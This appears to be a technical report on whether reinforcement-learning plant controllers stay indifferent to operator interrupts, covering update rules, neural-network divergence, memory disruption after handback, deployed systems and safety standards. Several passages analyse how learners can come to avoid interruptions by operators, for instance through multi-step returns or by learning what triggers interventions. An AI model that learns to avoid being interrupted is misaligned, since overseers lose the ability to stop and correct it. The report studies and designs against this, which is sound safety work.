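A false reading can also hide the fact that an interrupt is impossible. Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) study this in *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a process with three states, x, y and z. An operator can interrupt the process only in y.

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| x | earns 15, moves to y | earns −1, stays in x |
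| y | earns 0.1, moves to z | earns 0.1, moves to x |
| z | earns −30, stays in z | earns 16, moves to y |

The best policy takes action a in state y and action b in state z, so the controller moves back and forth between the two states and earns a reward of 16.1 per round trip. Suppose an attacker, a software bug or a faulty sensor then makes z look like y to the controller. When it arrives in z, it follows the rule for y and takes action a. It loses 30 points, stays in z, and does the same at every step. The operator can't help, because the interrupt works only in y.

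A controller that satisfies Orseau and Armstrong's definition stays in that state permanently, because its exploration declines to zero. Åslund and colleagues conclude that designers must trade off the probability of following the best policy in the long run against the probability of escaping such a state. Earlier work on interruptibility assumed perfect perception, so it could aim to make the first probability one and ignore the second.

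We can calculate this trade-off from the table. If the controller always has a one-in-a-hundred chance of taking the wrong action, each visit to z earns about 15.7 points instead of 16 while its perception is sound. Once its perception fails, it takes an average of about 99 losing steps before a random b returns it to y, where the operator can interrupt it. With one wrong action in a thousand, the loss per visit falls to 0.03 points, but the average stay in z rises to 999 steps. If the controller errs more than about one time in thirty, the risk of mistakenly taking a in z outweighs the extra point that z offers, and the best policy is to go to x instead.

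Permanent random actions are hard to accept on a plant because some are dangerous in every state. Åslund and colleagues therefore reject the usual ε-greedy exploration, which never rules out any action. They propose ranking the actions by estimated value and giving the lowest-ranked ones a probability of zero or close to it. This protects a controller that knows which state it is in. But a controller in z that reads its state as y uses the ranking for y, so it can escape only if that ranking still allows b. Designers can't check in advance that the ranking will allow the needed action for every state that a faulty sensor might misreport.

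For a plant, the separate sensors that HSE recommends for protective systems seem better than permanent exploration. Even if the controller's pressure transmitter were stuck at a normal reading, a trip with its own transmitter would stop the plant at the limit, without waiting for the controller to discover the fault by chance while exploring.

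## Do the results carry over to neural networks and working plants?

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa do not carry over to neural networks. The update rules still give a reasonable idea of which learners will respond to interrupts, but they no longer guarantee that the estimates will settle on the right values, or settle at all. Controllers in working plants have often learned in a simulator, so the question doesn't arise for them. The best-documented controller that did learn from its own plant used a different kind of update than the proofs cover.

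### When states share weights

A table needs a separate entry for every state and action, which is impossible for most plants. Fifty sensors with ten levels each would give 10⁵⁰ states. A neural network instead calculates its estimates from the sensor readings, using a large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Correcting the estimate for one state changes weights that also affect the estimates for other states, so those shift too. This helps a controller cope with states it has never visited, but the proofs assume that correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged.

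Learners are no longer guaranteed to converge when they combine approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which textbooks call the *deadly triad*. Q-learning with a neural network has all three, and interrupts make the data more off-policy by changing which actions the plant receives.

A small example, adapted from a standard one, shows what can go wrong. A plant goes from normal to high pressure. The controller can then run on or stop, and either choice ends the run. No step earns any reward, so every true value is 0. The "network" has a single weight w for running on. It estimates the value of running on as w at normal pressure and 2w at high pressure. Its estimate for stopping is separate and already correct at 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.1, and w starts at 1.

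Without interrupts, the controller keeps running in both states. The first step has a target of 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which raises w by 8 percent. The second step has a target of 0, which lowers w by 40 percent. Each run therefore shrinks w by about a third, and the estimates converge to 0.

Suppose an operator always stops the plant at high pressure. The log correctly records the stop, so the second step updates the estimate for stopping and doesn't change w. The first step still raises w by 8 percent on each run, because Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions, which here is the value of continuing to run. After 100 runs, w is about 2,200.

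Sarsa converges here because its target uses the action the plant actually receives, which is the stop, so w falls by 10 percent on every run. Safe Sarsa diverges, as Q-learning does, because its target uses the action its base policy would have chosen, which is to keep running. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa both look ahead to an action that the operator prevented. This makes them indifferent to interrupts when values are stored in a table, but it makes them diverge when values share a weight, because no data ever correct the value of the prevented action.

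Real networks have far more weights, and programmers usually calculate the targets with an older copy of the network, which they refresh from time to time. This *target network* often keeps training stable, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. In the example, each refresh could still multiply w by up to 1.8.

### Thin data near the interrupt

A network can also converge and still be wrong near the interrupts. Where a stop always works, a table keeps its starting values for the actions the stop prevents, but a network extrapolates their values from nearby data.

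Suppose a reactor's margin is 5 an hour at 160 °C, 7 at 170 °C and 8 at 180 °C. Whenever the controller proposes 190 °C, the operators set 170 °C instead. A side reaction would reduce the margin to 4 at 190 °C, but nobody has data on that. A straight line fitted to the three known points predicts 9.7 at 190 °C, so the controller keeps proposing it and the operators keep overriding it. Each override adds a record at 170 °C, which doesn't correct the error at 190 °C. With different data, the line could slope the other way, and the controller would avoid the best setting.

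Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar problem on real equipment. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran the chillers that cool water for air conditioning at a university campus and a mixed-use building. Its neural networks were trained on several months of data from the existing rule-based controller, which nearly always made the same choices, so they extrapolated poorly to actions it hadn't tried. Early versions often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the state alone, yet still had a low average error because the actions in the data hardly varied.

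Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER, although the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much. A plant that hands control to a rule-based fallback during interrupts collects the same uninformative data, which makes up a larger share of the log the longer the fallback runs.

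BCOOLER also shows how a common safeguard can create a response to interrupts. It uses ten networks with different random starting weights and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. When the networks disagree about an action, BCOOLER lowers that action's score in 95 percent of its decisions and raises it in the other 5 percent to encourage exploration. Networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so a controller of this kind would probably avoid a region where operators often step in, even if nobody penalised interrupts. The reactor controller with no such safeguard would propose 190 °C too often. Without interrupts, both controllers would have collected the missing data.

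### Where common algorithms take the next action

In Langlois and Everitt's theory, a table-based learner's response to interrupts can be predicted from its objective, which depends largely on where the update gets the next action from. Engineers can check this source in the neural-network algorithms they use. The classification below is an unproved inference from the update rules. It assumes that the log holds the executed action and that the estimates become accurate, which the previous examples give reason to doubt.

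*DQN* (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with the same target but a network in place of the table.

*DDPG* (deep deterministic policy gradient) suits continuous actions such as valve positions, where finding the action with the highest Q is difficult. It trains an *actor*, a network μ that outputs an action, and a *critic*, a network that estimates Q. The critic's target is r + γ Q(s′, μ(s′)), so the next action comes from the current actor. *SAC* (soft actor-critic) is similar, but its actor chooses at random among good actions, and it adds a bonus for keeping the choice random. Both algorithms then adjust the actor towards actions for which the critic's estimates are high. If the critic is extrapolating in a region where operators always step in, these adjustments rely on the extrapolated estimates.

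*PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) has a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions. PPO makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than the critic predicted, and less likely if they were worse. Those rewards come from the executed trajectory, including any interrupts.

| Algorithm | What the update uses after the first reward | Closest table-based learner | Expected response to interrupts |
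|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Highest-valued action | Q-learning | None |
| DDPG | Current actor's action | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| SAC | Action drawn from the current actor | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Any of these with n-step returns | Rewards from n − 1 more executed steps, then as above | No exact match | To interrupts in those n − 1 steps |
| PPO | Executed trajectory and the critic | No exact match | To later interrupts, and often to present ones |

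The fourth row is easy to miss, because many programmers turn on multi-step returns simply to speed up training. In the earlier example of a plant that earns 1 per step, running forever is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose an operator stops this plant for two steps, which earn nothing, right after the step that the learner is updating. The two kinds of update have these targets:

One-step: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

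Three-step: 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 8.29

The three-step learner lowers its estimate of the earlier action's value because of the stop. Rainbow, a DQN variant, also uses multi-step updates, although Leike and colleagues switched it to one-step updates before their test. Two plants could therefore run the same algorithm, and the step count in the settings file would determine whether the controller learns to avoid operators.

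### What masking leaves behind

When an operator overrides the controller, PPO's actor update can wrongly attribute the outcome of the operator's action to the action the controller proposed. A natural remedy is to *mask* the interrupted steps, leaving them out of the actor's update. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated drone in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*.

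Masking removes the false credit, but interrupts still influence the actor through the steps before them. PPO usually judges an action by its *advantage*, which it builds from the critic's errors:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Advantage at t = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Here V is the critic's estimate, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count. Conrad and colleagues calculate all the advantages first and then set those of the interrupted steps to zero, so the advantages of earlier steps still include the errors from the interrupt.

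Suppose an operator stops the plant that earns 1 per step, with V at 10 in every state and λ at 0.95. The stop lasts three steps, which earn nothing, so each has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. The controller's last action before the takeover was ordinary, with an error of 0. But its advantage is −(0.855 + 0.731 + 0.625), or about −2.2, so PPO makes it less likely. The mask doesn't apply to this step, because the controller took the action itself.

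Setting λ to 0 would remove the later errors from the sum, but the interrupt would still affect the actor through the critic. Conrad and colleagues train the critic on returns from the executed trajectory, interrupts included. If high pressure always leads to three stopped steps, the critic learns a value of 0.729 × 10 = 7.29 for high pressure. An action that leads from normal to high pressure then has an error of 1 + 0.9 × 7.29 − 10, or about −2.4. This penalty is about the same as before, even though every interrupted step is still masked.

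In Conrad and colleagues' designs, the actor and critic share the layers that first process the sensor readings. Training the critic on interrupted returns can therefore change the actor's input.

This influence may do little harm in the drone study, because the training software starts interrupts at random and so doesn't consistently tie them to any particular state or action. On a plant, takeovers cluster around alarm limits, so the same few actions would be blamed repeatedly. Conrad and colleagues use the mask only to keep unexecuted proposals out of the actor's update. They want the critic to estimate returns under the interruption process, and never intended the mask to make the drone indifferent to interrupts.

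Masked PPO therefore behaves somewhat like ordinary Sarsa, in that an override at the current step doesn't affect the update but later ones do. To remove the remaining influence, the critic would have to estimate the reward the plant would have received without interrupts. That is off-policy learning, and combining it with a neural network critic that bootstraps brings back the deadly triad.

### Experiments with approximate learners

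Few experiments measure how learners that don't use a table learn to respond to interrupts. Leike and colleagues' comparison of A2C and Rainbow fits the classification, but it covers one small grid. Riedl and Harrison's stop-button experiments used tabular Q-learning, so they don't show whether the results carry over to neural networks.

Richard Möhn tried a different task in an informal notebook. In *cart-pole*, a standard exercise, a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The cart's position and speed vary continuously, so a learner can't keep a separate entry for every state and has to group states or share estimates between them. Möhn compared runs in which the episode ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right with runs that had no such limit. He tested Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that passes each correction back to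 earlier steps. Each combination ran for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes.

Both learners spent more time on the left when Möhn interrupted them. The cart's average position moved from −0.056 to −0.116 with Sarsa(λ), and from −0.074 to −0.160 with Q-learning. To make the comparison fair, Möhn left out everything in the uninterrupted runs after the cart first crossed the limit.

In Möhn's test, interrupts changed Q-learning more than they changed Sarsa(λ). This doesn't contradict the theory, because the proofs of indifference don't cover interrupts that end the episode instead of replacing an action, as Möhn's do. A trip recorded as termination has the same effect. Möhn lists a test with a proper interruption policy as future work.

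The shifts are also small compared with the standard deviation of the positions, which was roughly 0.4 to 0.5. Möhn had concluded in an earlier notebook that interrupts noticeably influence both algorithms. He later wrote that he had ignored large differences between runs, and that Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire had pointed out flaws in his method. The second notebook uses ten times as much data, and he says it left him with "more questions than answers". The experiment is weak evidence about either algorithm, but it is a useful warning about how much data such a test needs.

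### Learned controllers in working plants

Companies have described several learned controllers that run real equipment. Their accounts mostly concern savings and say much less about how the controllers learn.

| System | Method | Does it learn in operation? | How do operators take over? | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, ENEOS Materials, Japan | FKDPP | Trained on a simulator; further learning not stated | They can stop it and return to ordinary control | In routine use in 2026 |
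| Gas treatment, Aramco, Saudi Arabia | Several FKDPP agents | Trained on a simulator; further learning not stated | Not stated | Running but under evaluation in October 2025 |
| Data-centre airflow, Meta | Reinforcement learning; exact algorithm unclear | Trained on a simulator; further learning unclear | Unclear | In use in August 2026 |
| Data-centre cooling, Google | Neural networks that predict energy use | Improves with new data | They can leave AI control at any time | Running in 2018; later status unclear |
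| Building chillers, Google and Trane | BCOOLER | Retrained daily | A switch, plus automatic fallback | Two trials in 2021 |

Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP) is a reinforcement learning algorithm from the automation company Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. At ENEOS Materials, it controls two valves on a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust these valves about every 15 minutes. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators first spent six months reviewing the controller's suggestions and entering them by hand. In early 2022, the controller then ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover. The plant's alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout.

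Operators could easily have taken over during those 35 days. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned him several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. If they had stopped it, and if the controller had been learning from the plant, its data would have reflected what surprised the operators rather than what was dangerous.

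Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the controller changed after a maintenance shutdown that spring. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model could stay in use even though the plant had been modified. The later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 and drew on operating data from the first. If so, data from the plant did influence the controller, but engineers decided what to change. Yokogawa does not say in either account whether FKDPP also learns while it runs, or give its update rule.

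Aramco uses several FKDPP agents together to control acid gas removal at its Fadhili gas plant. Yokogawa (2025) reports 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5 percent less power, and a significant drop in manual interventions. If the agents ever learned online, a drop in interventions might only mean that they had learned to avoid whatever makes operators step in, like the reactor controller that settled at 175 °C.

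Meta also trains its controller in a simulator, which models weather, server load and cooling equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company has used AI to set airflow since 2021 and reports 20 percent less fan energy and 4 percent less water in a pilot region. Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) repeats those figures and says the approach is no longer an experiment. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are hard to compare between sites.

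Not every plant has a good simulator. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists the lack of one among the main obstacles in data centres, along with limited historical data. The alternative is to train the controller on the plant's own data, including the operator interrupts.

Google's data-centre system learned from its own operation. Gamble and Gao report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) that its energy savings grew from 12 to about 30 percent over nine months as training data accumulated. Every five minutes, its networks predicted the effects of possible actions, and the local control system checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out. When operators exited AI control, the site returned to its ordinary rules. Google does not appear to have said publicly whether the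 system was still running in 2025 or 2026.

Sources disagree about whether Gamble and Gao's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it without a primary source that rules out predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead with a model of the plant. This caution is reasonable, since Lazic, Lu and colleagues call their own Google controller a reinforcement learning agent in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, although it works by predictive control. On the other side, Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER's core algorithm is similar to the one in Gamble and Gao's system. For interruptibility, the label matters less than where the data came from, and this system learned from a plant where people could step in.

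### A controller that retrained every day

BCOOLER is the most useful case because Luo and colleagues describe its learning in detail. Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and the building's rule-based controller running on alternate days for comparison. BCOOLER used 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. The building accepted its commands only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rule-based controller if BCOOLER broke a limit by too much, if it found no permitted action, or if either company was uncomfortable with its actions.

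BCOOLER retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far. The target for each action was the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes, measured along the executed trajectory without bootstrapping. Luo and colleagues chose this target partly because off-policy training on logged data is known to be problematic. The choice was probably sound engineering, and it avoids the deadly triad, but it also gives up the look-ahead that keeps interrupts from changing what Q-learning learns.

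BCOOLER acted every five minutes and had a 15-minute horizon, so a takeover could affect the targets of only about three earlier decisions, or none if the software cut the targets off at the takeover. Training would therefore give a controller like this almost no incentive to avoid an interrupt an hour away. Within the 15 minutes, though, an interrupt could improve the score of the actions that led to it. A chiller that a protective system has shut down uses no power, so the actions just before the shutdown would look economical. Only BCOOLER's separate limits, such as those on water temperature, would penalize these actions, and the water may not warm up enough in 15 minutes to exceed its limit.

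The building's management system could also change BCOOLER's commands if they failed its safety checks. Luo and colleagues include this system in their description of how the plant responds to an action, which suggests they wanted the controller to take such changes into account. That makes sense for permanent safety checks. But they don't say whether the training data contained the command BCOOLER sent or the one the equipment received, so outside engineers can't tell what the networks learned from changed commands.

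## Is it safe to hand control back after an override?

Handback isn't always safe, even if the controller has stopped learning and its policy is fixed. Many policies act on a memory of recent events as well as on the latest readings, and an override can leave that memory wrong. Control engineers have long dealt with a simple version of this problem. An override can also leave the plant in a state that was rare in training.

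### An integral term that keeps growing

The most common industrial controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its output is

u = kp × e + ki × (past errors added up over time) + kd × (rate of change of e)

where e is the gap between the setpoint and the measurement. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, cite a survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 percent of regulatory controllers used this algorithm. Engineers often leave out the derivative term, as the example below does.

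The integral term accumulates past error. Once the error has gone to zero, it supplies the steady output that keeps the plant at its setpoint. But if an operator has set the valve by hand, the error persists whatever the controller outputs, and the integral keeps growing. Engineers call this *integral windup*. It also happens when a valve is already fully open or, according to the teaching notebook *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer*, when a valve stem sticks.

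Suppose a controller holds a tank at 80 °C with a steam valve 40 percent open. It adds 2 points of valve opening for each degree the tank is too cold, and its integral term grows by 0.5 points per minute for each degree. An operator then sets the valve to 30 percent for 20 minutes, and the tank runs at 76 °C (assuming the temperature drops at once). At 4 degrees too cold, the integral grows by 2 points a minute, from 40 to 80. At handback the controller sets the valve to 2 × 4 + 80 = 88 percent, a jump of 58 points. The tank will then overheat, because the integral shrinks only while the tank is above 80 °C. At 4 degrees too hot, the integral would need 20 minutes to get back to 40.

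The controller's settings are the same before and after the takeover, so a check for changed parameters would find nothing.

### Bumpless transfer

The usual remedy is to make the integral follow what the plant actually receives. Åström and Murray add the difference between the executed and the proposed output to its input:

rate of change of the integral = ki × e + kaw × (executed output − proposed output)

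With kaw at 1 per minute, the integral in the example settles at 24. The controller's proposed output is then 2 × 4 + 24 = 32 percent, and the two terms cancel: 0.5 × 4 + 1 × (30 − 32) = 0. The valve moves by 2 percentage points at handback instead of 58.

This correction is a form of *anti-windup*. Using it during manual control makes the transfer back to automatic nearly *bumpless*. *Implementation*, a textbook chapter on PID controllers, defines a bumpless transfer as one in which the manual and automatic outputs coincide at the moment of switching. Some commercial controllers match the two outputs exactly. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID block that calculates the integral that would have produced the operator's output. Here, that integral is 22.

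Lecture slides from 2010 by KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, list two cruder methods for handling actuators at their limits. The controller can stop updating its memory or, under some conditions, reset the integral to zero. Both methods leave a bump in the slides' example.

| Treatment of the integral during the takeover | Integral at handback | Valve command at handback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep adding errors | 80 | 88% |
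| Freeze it | 40 | 48% |
| Reset it to zero | 0 | 8% |
| Track the executed output (kaw = 1) | 24 | 32% |
| Calculate it from the operator's output | 22 | 30% |

Resetting the integral is the worst choice for a tank that is already cold, because it nearly closes the steam valve. It also erases the old integral value, which reflected the roughly 40 percent steam the tank needs.

Tracking requires the executed output, which a correct learning log also needs. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* recommends measuring the valve's position and feeding it back to the controller. If a hand valve downstream sends no signal, the integral will wind up despite the correction.

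Engineers can repair an integral because it is a single number with a known meaning. Some controllers have a larger memory, such as an *observer*, which is a running model that estimates quantities the sensors don't measure. Åström and Murray correct the observer in a similar way, by giving it the executed input instead of the commanded one. A recurrent neural network's memory is harder to correct because nobody can calculate what it should contain after a takeover.

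### A drone that has to remember

A *recurrent* network passes a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks* (2015), Heess, Hunt and colleagues trained such networks to combine noisy sensor readings over time and work out unknown properties of the system they controlled.

Conrad and colleagues, whose masked PPO updates came up earlier, provide the most direct evidence on what an override does to this kind of memory. Their simulated drone crosses a 20-by-20-metre area among ten other aircraft. It tracks at most three of them, often with outdated positions. It sees its destination for 5 steps, then flies for 40 without seeing it. A policy without memory levelled off at about 10 percent success with only three other aircraft, while the recurrent policy learned to cope with ten.

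To measure the effect of an override, Conrad and colleagues flew each simulated mission twice with the same starting conditions and random seed, and a supervisor took over for a while in only one of the flights. The main study used 500 such pairs per setting, with overrides of 10 or 20 steps that began at step 100 or 140. A step is a tenth of a second. They excluded pairs with a collision during the override or within 15 steps of handback, to avoid attributing collisions caused by the supervisor to the policy.

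The tests used five kinds of supervisor. The first follows simple rules and has only the policy's observations. The second knows the true positions of all the aircraft and takes the safe turn closest to the goal. The third turns away from the nearest aircraft. The fourth is antagonistic and heads away from the goal and towards traffic, though it avoids an immediate collision. The fifth flies straight on, like a drone that has lost its radio link. This last supervisor never appeared in training.

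A *lost success* is a pair in which the interrupted flight fails and the uninterrupted one succeeds. With 20-step overrides, this happened in 30 percent of pairs under the antagonistic supervisor and in about 23 percent under either the simple rules or the straight course. The supervisor with full information and a goal did the least harm, but its overrides still caused some failures.

These percentages probably overstate the net harm, because they count the missions an override ruined but not the ones it rescued. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80 percent of flights with or without an override, but the override randomly changes which flights succeed. Then 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of pairs would be lost successes, even though the override did no net harm. Differences between conditions are therefore more informative than any single rate.

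The clearest difference in Conrad and colleagues' results is between one long override and several short ones. Four overrides of five steps led to about 30 percent lost successes, two of ten steps to 37 percent, and one of twenty steps to 48 percent. Three overrides of ten steps led to only 35 percent, despite the longer total. These rates are higher than those in the comparison of supervisors, so they should be compared only with each other. Conrad and colleagues suggest that short spells of normal flying let the memory partly recover. On a controller that acts every 180 seconds, like the one on the ETA heating network, twenty steps would be an hour, and many manual takeovers probably last longer.

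### Moving the memory without moving the drone

An override changes both the drone's position and its memory, and either could cause the later failures. To separate them, Conrad and colleagues added a third flight to each pair. It repeats the uninterrupted flight until the moment of handback, when they replace the drone's memory with the memory from the interrupted flight. The drone then has the same position and current readings as in the uninterrupted flight, and only its memory differs.

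This transplant raised the rate of collisions after handback "by 4.6%". Conrad and colleagues probably mean percentage points, since their collision rates are proportions of pairs, but they don't say so. That would be about five more collisions per hundred flights. If the rise were relative, a rate of 0.15, for example, would go up to only 0.157.

The test has a weakness under either interpretation. The memory largely encodes the drone's position, and after two seconds of different steering the two flights may be a few metres apart. The transplanted memory may have been accurate for the interrupted flight and become wrong only when Conrad and colleagues moved it. In a real handback, the memory and the position come from the same flight. A useful control would be to transplant memory from an uninterrupted flight that is equally far away.

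Other results that don't have this problem also suggest that memory plays a role. Conrad and colleagues trained linear models to predict facts about the flight from the hidden state. These models became less accurate after an override, especially about past events, because new readings can't restore that information. Lost successes made up 39 percent of the quarter of flights with the smallest drop in accuracy and 54 percent of the quarter with the largest. The association remained after they adjusted for the drone's displacement, its heading error and the distance to the nearest aircraft. It may still not be causal, since a difficult encounter could both disturb the memory and cause the failure.

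The damage seems to last because of feedback. When Conrad and colleagues gave the two networks identical readings after handback, the differences between their memories kept shrinking, but in actual flights they shrank much less. A changed memory leads to different steering, the drone then encounters different traffic, and the resulting readings change its memory again.

Resetting the memory at handback made collisions more frequent because, much as in the steam valve example, it erased information the drone still needed about its destination and the traffic. Freezing or masking the observations during the override didn't reliably help either.

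### Telling the network about the override

The standard network was trained with random overrides and already received the executed actions as inputs, but nothing in its inputs distinguished its own actions from a supervisor's. Conrad and colleagues therefore added two inputs: the action the policy had proposed at the previous step, and a flag that is 1 if a supervisor replaced that action. They tried three ways of using these inputs.

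The *dual-feature* design processes the override inputs and the ordinary observations separately, then feeds both into one memory. The *dual-memory* design gives each its own memory and combines the two only when choosing an action. The *gated* design uses the override inputs to scale and shift the observations before they reach the memory, so the network can learn to give some readings less weight during a takeover.

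| Test | Standard recurrent network | Three override-aware designs |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after handback, scheduled overrides | 0.15 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Lost successes, scheduled overrides | 0.23 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Lost successes, random takeovers that become likelier near traffic | 0.47 | 0.24–0.38 |
| Lost successes, human operator | about 0.65 | 0.21–0.25 |

All three designs did about as well as the standard network or better when nobody interrupted them.

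The test most like a plant trip used a supervisor that always took control when another aircraft came within 2 metres. It handed control back once every aircraft was at least 3 metres away, or after 60 steps. The dual-feature design had a lost-success rate of 0.24 and the gated design 0.29, but the dual-memory design reached about 0.47, hardly better than the standard network. A design that works for scheduled overrides may therefore fail when overrides depend on the state, as they usually do in a plant.

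In the human test, a single operator interrupted 40 episodes per design. The gap between 0.65 and 0.25 is probably too large to be due to chance. But the operator chose when to step in and how to steer, so the designs didn't face the same overrides. The main simulation is two-dimensional, with simplified sensors and traffic. Conrad and colleagues want to repeat the training with more random seeds. None of the tests involved an industrial plant.

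### Which plant controllers carry memory

Conrad and colleagues classify low-level PID control of an aircraft as unaffected by overrides, because it can recompute its commands from the aircraft's current state. This is true of the proportional term but not the integral term, as the steam valve example shows. Overrides can therefore disrupt PID loops, but in practice tracking protects them well where engineers have set it up correctly.

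The same protection can extend to some learned controllers. In *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem*, Lawrence, Stewart and colleagues (2020) treat a PID controller as a very small neural network and use reinforcement learning to tune its settings, including one for anti-windup. The trained controller's memory is still an integral that engineers can read and set.

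Recurrent policies don't have this advantage, and researchers have proposed them for industrial tasks. *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (2019) uses one because the extra memory can improve control in practice, although a true Markov decision process wouldn't need it. *Direct Load Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads Based on Sparse Observations* (2017) uses the same type of network as the drone's to control heating and cooling devices from few measurements. On the ETA network, a recurrent policy might help estimate the heat stored in the tank, but a takeover could then disturb that estimate.

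Designers can also give a controller memory by including the last ten readings in its inputs. An override stops directly affecting this memory ten steps after it ends, when the last reading from it drops out of the inputs. If the inputs include past actions, these should be the actions that were executed.

A controller with no memory can still perform badly after handback. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) warns that a robot policy can get worse when its observations differ greatly from those in its training data. Similarly, an operator who cools a reactor far below its normal range may leave a frozen controller with readings unlike those it was trained on. A bumpless transfer would smooth the first command but wouldn't improve the ones after it.

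### When to give control back

The ETA network's learned controller resumes as soon as the tank is back within its temperature limits. *ELEVATE* (2026), which switches a four-legged robot between several controllers, sets stricter conditions. It allows a controller to take over only after 0.3 seconds in which the body tilts by no more than 0.20 radians and every joint moves at less than 1.0 radian per second. Otherwise, the current controller keeps running and the software records the refused request. A plant could similarly require the temperature to stay well inside its limits for several minutes before handing back control, which would also prevent rapid switching at the limit.

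These conditions describe the machine's state and don't show whether the controller's memory is sound. *I3L* (2026) deals with one simple kind of memory, the queue of moves a robot has already planned. Its software discards the queue at takeover and again at release, and the robot holds still until the policy has made a new plan from current observations. Discarding a plan is safer than resetting a hidden state because the policy can immediately make another plan. A plant can often similarly hold its valves for a few seconds, but a long hold may be dangerous if a reaction is heating up.

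*Body and Soul* (2026) adds a check after handback. The software returns control to the robot's policy and looks for progress after a short series of new actions. This can reveal a bad memory that the state of the machine doesn't show, but only after the controller has begun to act on it. In a plant, the check would have to run long enough for the process to respond, and the rule-based controller would need to be ready to take over again throughout. In the steam valve example, the tank would at first warm towards its setpoint, as it should, and overheat only later.

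## What do safety standards require, and what would a proof of interruptibility add?

Functional safety standards require a stop that works whatever the controller does. They don't require proof that interrupts leave a learning controller's behaviour unchanged. Such a proof could support a claim about how often the plant will need the stop, but it wouldn't show that the stop works.

### Separating protection from control

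*Functional safety*, from the British regulator HSE, calls IEC 61508 the general benchmark of good practice. Committees have adapted it as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. Process plants use *safety instrumented systems*, which combine sensors, logic and final elements such as valves to detect a dangerous condition and bring the process to a safe state. A high-pressure trip is a simple example.

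Engineers first identify the hazards, then decide how much each risk has to fall and divide that reduction among protective measures. Suppose control failures would burst a vessel once in ten years, and the company will accept one burst in a thousand years. Protection then has to cut the frequency by a factor of 100. A single trip with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 would do this, as would two independent measures that each fail one time in ten.

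The controller itself can stay outside the safety system, but only under certain conditions. Omron, an automation company, reproduces IEC's own summary of them:

- Designers assume that the controller fails dangerously more often than 0.00001 times per hour.
- They demonstrate that it achieves the rate they assumed.
- They work out every dangerous failure mode that they could reasonably foresee.
- They keep the controller separate from all safety-related systems and independent of them.

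A rate of 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour is about one every 11 years. However well a learned controller does in trials, its designers can't claim it will need the trip only once a century. They also can't easily call learned responses to interrupts unforeseeable, because researchers have described them since at least 2016. A controller that causes trips because its software records zero penalty for a shutdown has a dangerous failure mode, even though every line of code works as written.

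Process engineers call the ordinary control system the *basic process control system*. It can sometimes count as protection too, for example when it closes a valve early enough to make a trip unnecessary. In a podcast episode, Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis discusses how much credit it should get for reducing risk. IEC 61511 caps that credit at a factor of 10, unless the company designs and manages the control system to the standard's requirements for safety systems. If the control system also caused the dangerous situation, the company can count it as at most one layer of protection against that situation.

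The rule-based fallback on the ETA heating network would be a protection layer of this kind on a more hazardous plant. Engineers could credit it with stopping at most nine accidents in ten, and only if a fault in the learned controller couldn't also disable the fallback. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which covers sites with major accident hazards, says companies should provide evidence that they have assigned safety functions to appropriate protection layers.

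### Which editions apply

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 still applies, but a third edition is close. Voting closes on 13 November 2026 for Part 1, which contains the general requirements (IEC, 2026), and Part 3, which covers software (IEC, 2026). IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, in May 2026. The 61508 Association, an industry group, expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

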